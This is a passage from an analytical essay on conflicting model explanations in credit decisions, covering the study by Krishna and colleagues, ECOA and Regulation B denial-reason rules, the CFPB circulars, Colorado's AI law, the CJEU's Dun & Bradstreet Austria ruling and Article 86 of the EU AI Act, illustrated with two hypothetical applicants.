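In a second study, Krishna and colleagues showed pairs of explanations to 25 people (24 according to the paper's introduction), about half from universities and half from industry. Each person saw five pairs, all explaining predictions by the network trained on defendants' records. In 68 per cent of responses, people thought the explanations mostly or completely disagreed. The researchers chose the pairs to show different levels of agreement, so this figure doesn't estimate how often explanations disagree in practice.

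Participants who saw any disagreement then said which explanation they would rely on, or answered "it depends". Their choices varied a lot, but they chose SHAP in two thirds of the disagreements that involved it. Krishna and colleagues report that in 86 per cent of responses, participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or didn't know how to resolve the disagreement.

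The question may partly explain this result, because participants learned what the model predicted but not what the explanation was for. Someone checking whether the model uses race needs a different explanation from a defendant who wants to contest the prediction, so there was no right answer without a stated purpose. Still, the study shows that few participants had a principled method of their own.

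No published study seems to have repeated the interviews or the choice study. Later papers have looked for causes of disagreement or ways to reduce it. *GRANITE* (2026) searches for regions of the input space where explanations agree. It also shows that methods can disagree about a feature that enters the model linearly, if one method masks it independently and the other accounts for its correlation with another feature. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) makes agreement between explainers part of the model's training. This may spare data scientists from having to choose between conflicting explanations, but explanations that agree can still fail to answer an applicant's question. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) finds that attributions also differ between models that make the same predictions, so the choice of model type can change the explanation without changing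 the decision.

### Credit denials in the United States

American lenders have to settle such disagreements whenever they write a denial notice. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) and Regulation B, which implements it, require a lender either to state its specific reasons or to tell the applicant about the right to request them within 60 days, according to the text quoted in America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*. The reasons must include the principal ones, and it isn't enough to tell applicants that they failed to reach a qualifying score.

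The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's (CFPB) official commentary on this duty, *Comment for 1002.9*, requires the reasons to accurately describe the factors that the lender actually scored, and forbids leaving out any principal reason. It sets no number of reasons, but the CFPB considers more than four unlikely to help the applicant. The lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. For example, it may give "length of residence" as a reason without saying whether the period was too short.

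The duty is therefore mainly one of faithfulness. The stated reasons don't have to be sufficient for the denial or include a change that would reverse it. Suppose a lender adds up points for ten factors, and an applicant misses the cut-off by 100 points, having lost about 10 on each. Each factor could rise by at most 20 points. If the notice lists four factors, raising all four as far as possible would add only 80 points, so the applicant still wouldn't get the loan. Raising the other six could add 120 points and reverse the denial with the four listed factors unchanged, so those four aren't sufficient for it.

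If a lender automatically denies certain applicants, such as those who are bankrupt, the commentary requires it to disclose the factor that triggered the denial. That factor alone guarantees the denial, so in this case the rule does produce a sufficient reason.

The commentary accepts two ways of selecting reasons from a scoring system, along with any method that gives substantially similar results. The lender can list the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average of all applicants, or furthest below the average of those who only just passed. In a system that adds up points, the first measure equals the factor's SHAP value with all applicants as the background, so it is no more reliable than SHAP as advice on what the applicant should change.

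Neither method suits the loan rule. If both scores are uniform between 0 and 1, the average applicant has 0.50 on each. A is 0.10 below average on x1 and 0.11 below on x2, so x2 ranks first, although x1 is the easier route to approval. For A′, who has A's two scores swapped, x1 ranks first.

Among people who only just passed, half have an x1 of about 0.50 and an x2 anywhere below that, and the other half have the reverse, so each score averages only 0.375. A is above both averages and, compared with this group, has no shortfall to report. This can't happen in a system that adds up points, because a denied applicant has a lower total than those who passed and must be below their average on at least one factor. A lender that uses a more complex model therefore can't assume that a method designed for scorecards will produce any reasons.

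Naming both scores is the safest notice for A because it is accurate and omits no reason, but it does not show that raising one score would be enough. A′ would get the same two reasons. When there are many factors and a notice has room for only four, similar applicants could get different reasons if two factors nearly tie for fourth place. The commentary does not require notices to be stable.

### The status of the CFPB's guidance

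The CFPB addressed credit decisions based on complex algorithms in two circulars, *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) and *Circular 2023-03* (2023). ABA Banking Journal (2022) quotes the bureau's view, from the first, that a lender can't excuse a failure to comply because its technology is "too complicated or opaque to understand". In the second, the bureau added that ticking reasons on its sample form is enough only if those reasons are specific and are the principal ones.

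The CFPB withdrew both circulars on May 12, 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance* page. This removed its advice on how the rules apply to complex models, but not the rules themselves. A later rule amended Regulation B, effective July 21, 2026. A summary by the law firm Cooley, *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, lists three changes, none of which concerns denial notices.

In the trade-press column *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices*, Liput (2026) reports that the bureau issued Circular 2026-03 on May 5, 2026, with much the same message as the withdrawn circulars. The report is unconfirmed, and Liput runs a company that sells risk-management services to lenders, so a lender shouldn't cite the circular without the official text. The duty to give accurate and specific reasons doesn't depend on the circular.

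According to Crosman (2026), in *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*, Colorado will separately require banks from January 1, 2027 to disclose their use of AI, show customers all the data the AI used to deny a loan and give them a way to correct errors. For A, that means both scores. Such a list is only trivially sufficient, since it doesn't show which items mattered.

### The European right to an explanation

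European law comes closer to requiring counterfactuals. In the leading case, C-203/22, a mobile operator in Austria refused a customer, CK, a contract worth €10 a month, based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in solely automated decisions that significantly affect them. Dun & Bradstreet told CK only that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting".

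In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the claimant, CK, had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company actually applied to her data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, and must let her understand which of her data the company used. A complex formula or a description of every step is not enough, and the complexity of the processing does not excuse the company from explaining it.

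Under the judgment, the Vienna court could find it "sufficiently transparent and intelligible", for profiling of this kind, to tell the person how far a variation in their data would have led to a different result. A counterfactual is therefore one acceptable form of explanation, but not a compulsory one. The judgment doesn't specify whether the variation should be the smallest, or whether several should be listed.

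The right also doesn't require recourse. The judges say its main purpose is to let people express their view of a decision and contest it, which they can't fully do unless they understand the reasons for it. Wachter and colleagues wanted explanations to help people understand and contest decisions, and also to show them how to get a better result in future. An expert thought the data the company should disclose included CK's date of birth and sex. She couldn't act on a counterfactual that changed her sex, but it might give her strong grounds for a challenge.

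The expert appointed by the Vienna court also wanted the company to disclose its formula, the value it gave CK for each factor and the intervals within which that value stays the same. The intervals would have shown CK which changes in her data made no difference, much like the ranges on an explanation card. The Court of Justice didn't adopt this list.

Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act adds a further right. A person significantly and adversely affected by a decision can ask whoever used a high-risk AI system in making it to explain the system's role and the decision's main elements. High-risk systems include those that assess individuals' creditworthiness. Unlike the GDPR right, Article 86 doesn't require the decision to be fully automated, so it matters most when an employee decides with the help of a score. It applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the right, and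 its wording doesn't require sufficient reasons or a counterfactual.

The Act as adopted in 2024 requires lenders to give this explanation from August 2, 2026, but it's unclear whether the Digital Omnibus, a later amendment, has changed that date.

### The notices for A and A′

The table shows notices that each rule could plausibly support for A, at (0.40, 0.39), and A′, at (0.39, 0.40).

| Rule and form of notice | A | A′ |
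|---|---|---|
| Regulation B, largest shortfall from the average applicant first | "Second score; first score" | "First score; second score" |
| Colorado, data used | "First score 0.40, second score 0.39" | "First score 0.39, second score 0.40" |
| GDPR, nearest change | "You would have got the loan if your first score had been 0.10 higher" | "You would have got the loan if your second score had been 0.10 higher" |
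| GDPR, every single-score change | "First score 0.10 higher, or second score 0.11 higher" | "First score 0.11 higher, or second score 0.10 higher" |
| GDPR, cut-offs | "You would have got the loan if either score had been at least 0.50" | The same |
| AI Act, if it applies | "The system compared both scores with a cut-off of 0.50, and both were too low" | The same |

Only the notice based on the nearest change gives the two applicants substantially different information. The notice with the cut-offs uses the same rule but avoids the jump, because it states the level to reach instead of the distance from each person's score. It also includes everything A needs to know to get the loan. Few real models can be put into one sentence, so most lenders would have to choose which changes to mention.

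### Checking explanations in deployed systems

A notice can satisfy any of these descriptions and still misrepresent the model. In CK's case, the Vienna court saw clear signs that the company's explanation was contrary to the facts, because the information CK received, including a score, presented her as having very good credit, whereas the actual profiling had rated her unable to afford €10 a month. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that if the two results did differ, the company had to explain how it had obtained the actual result.

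A court examined the explanation given to one person, so the case can't show how often deployed explanations are wrong. The case also took years. The Austrian data protection authority first ordered the company to provide the information, and in October 2019 a court found that the company had infringed the GDPR. CK was still trying to enforce that decision when the case reached Luxembourg.

CK couldn't have found the cause of the contradiction from the company's answer alone. The expert had proposed giving her a list of scores that the company had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so she could check the explanation against them. Such a list could reveal other people's data or trade secrets. The Court of Justice ruled that a company that objects on these grounds must give the disputed information to the supervisory authority or a court, which decides how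 much the person may see. National law can't exclude access as a rule just because a trade secret is involved.

An authority with that access could run the model on changed inputs and compare the results with the notice. It would have to do the search itself because a lender can train a model so that a standard counterfactual generator gives misleading results, as Slack and colleagues showed. For A, the check takes two queries, one with x1 at 0.50 and one with x2 at 0.50.
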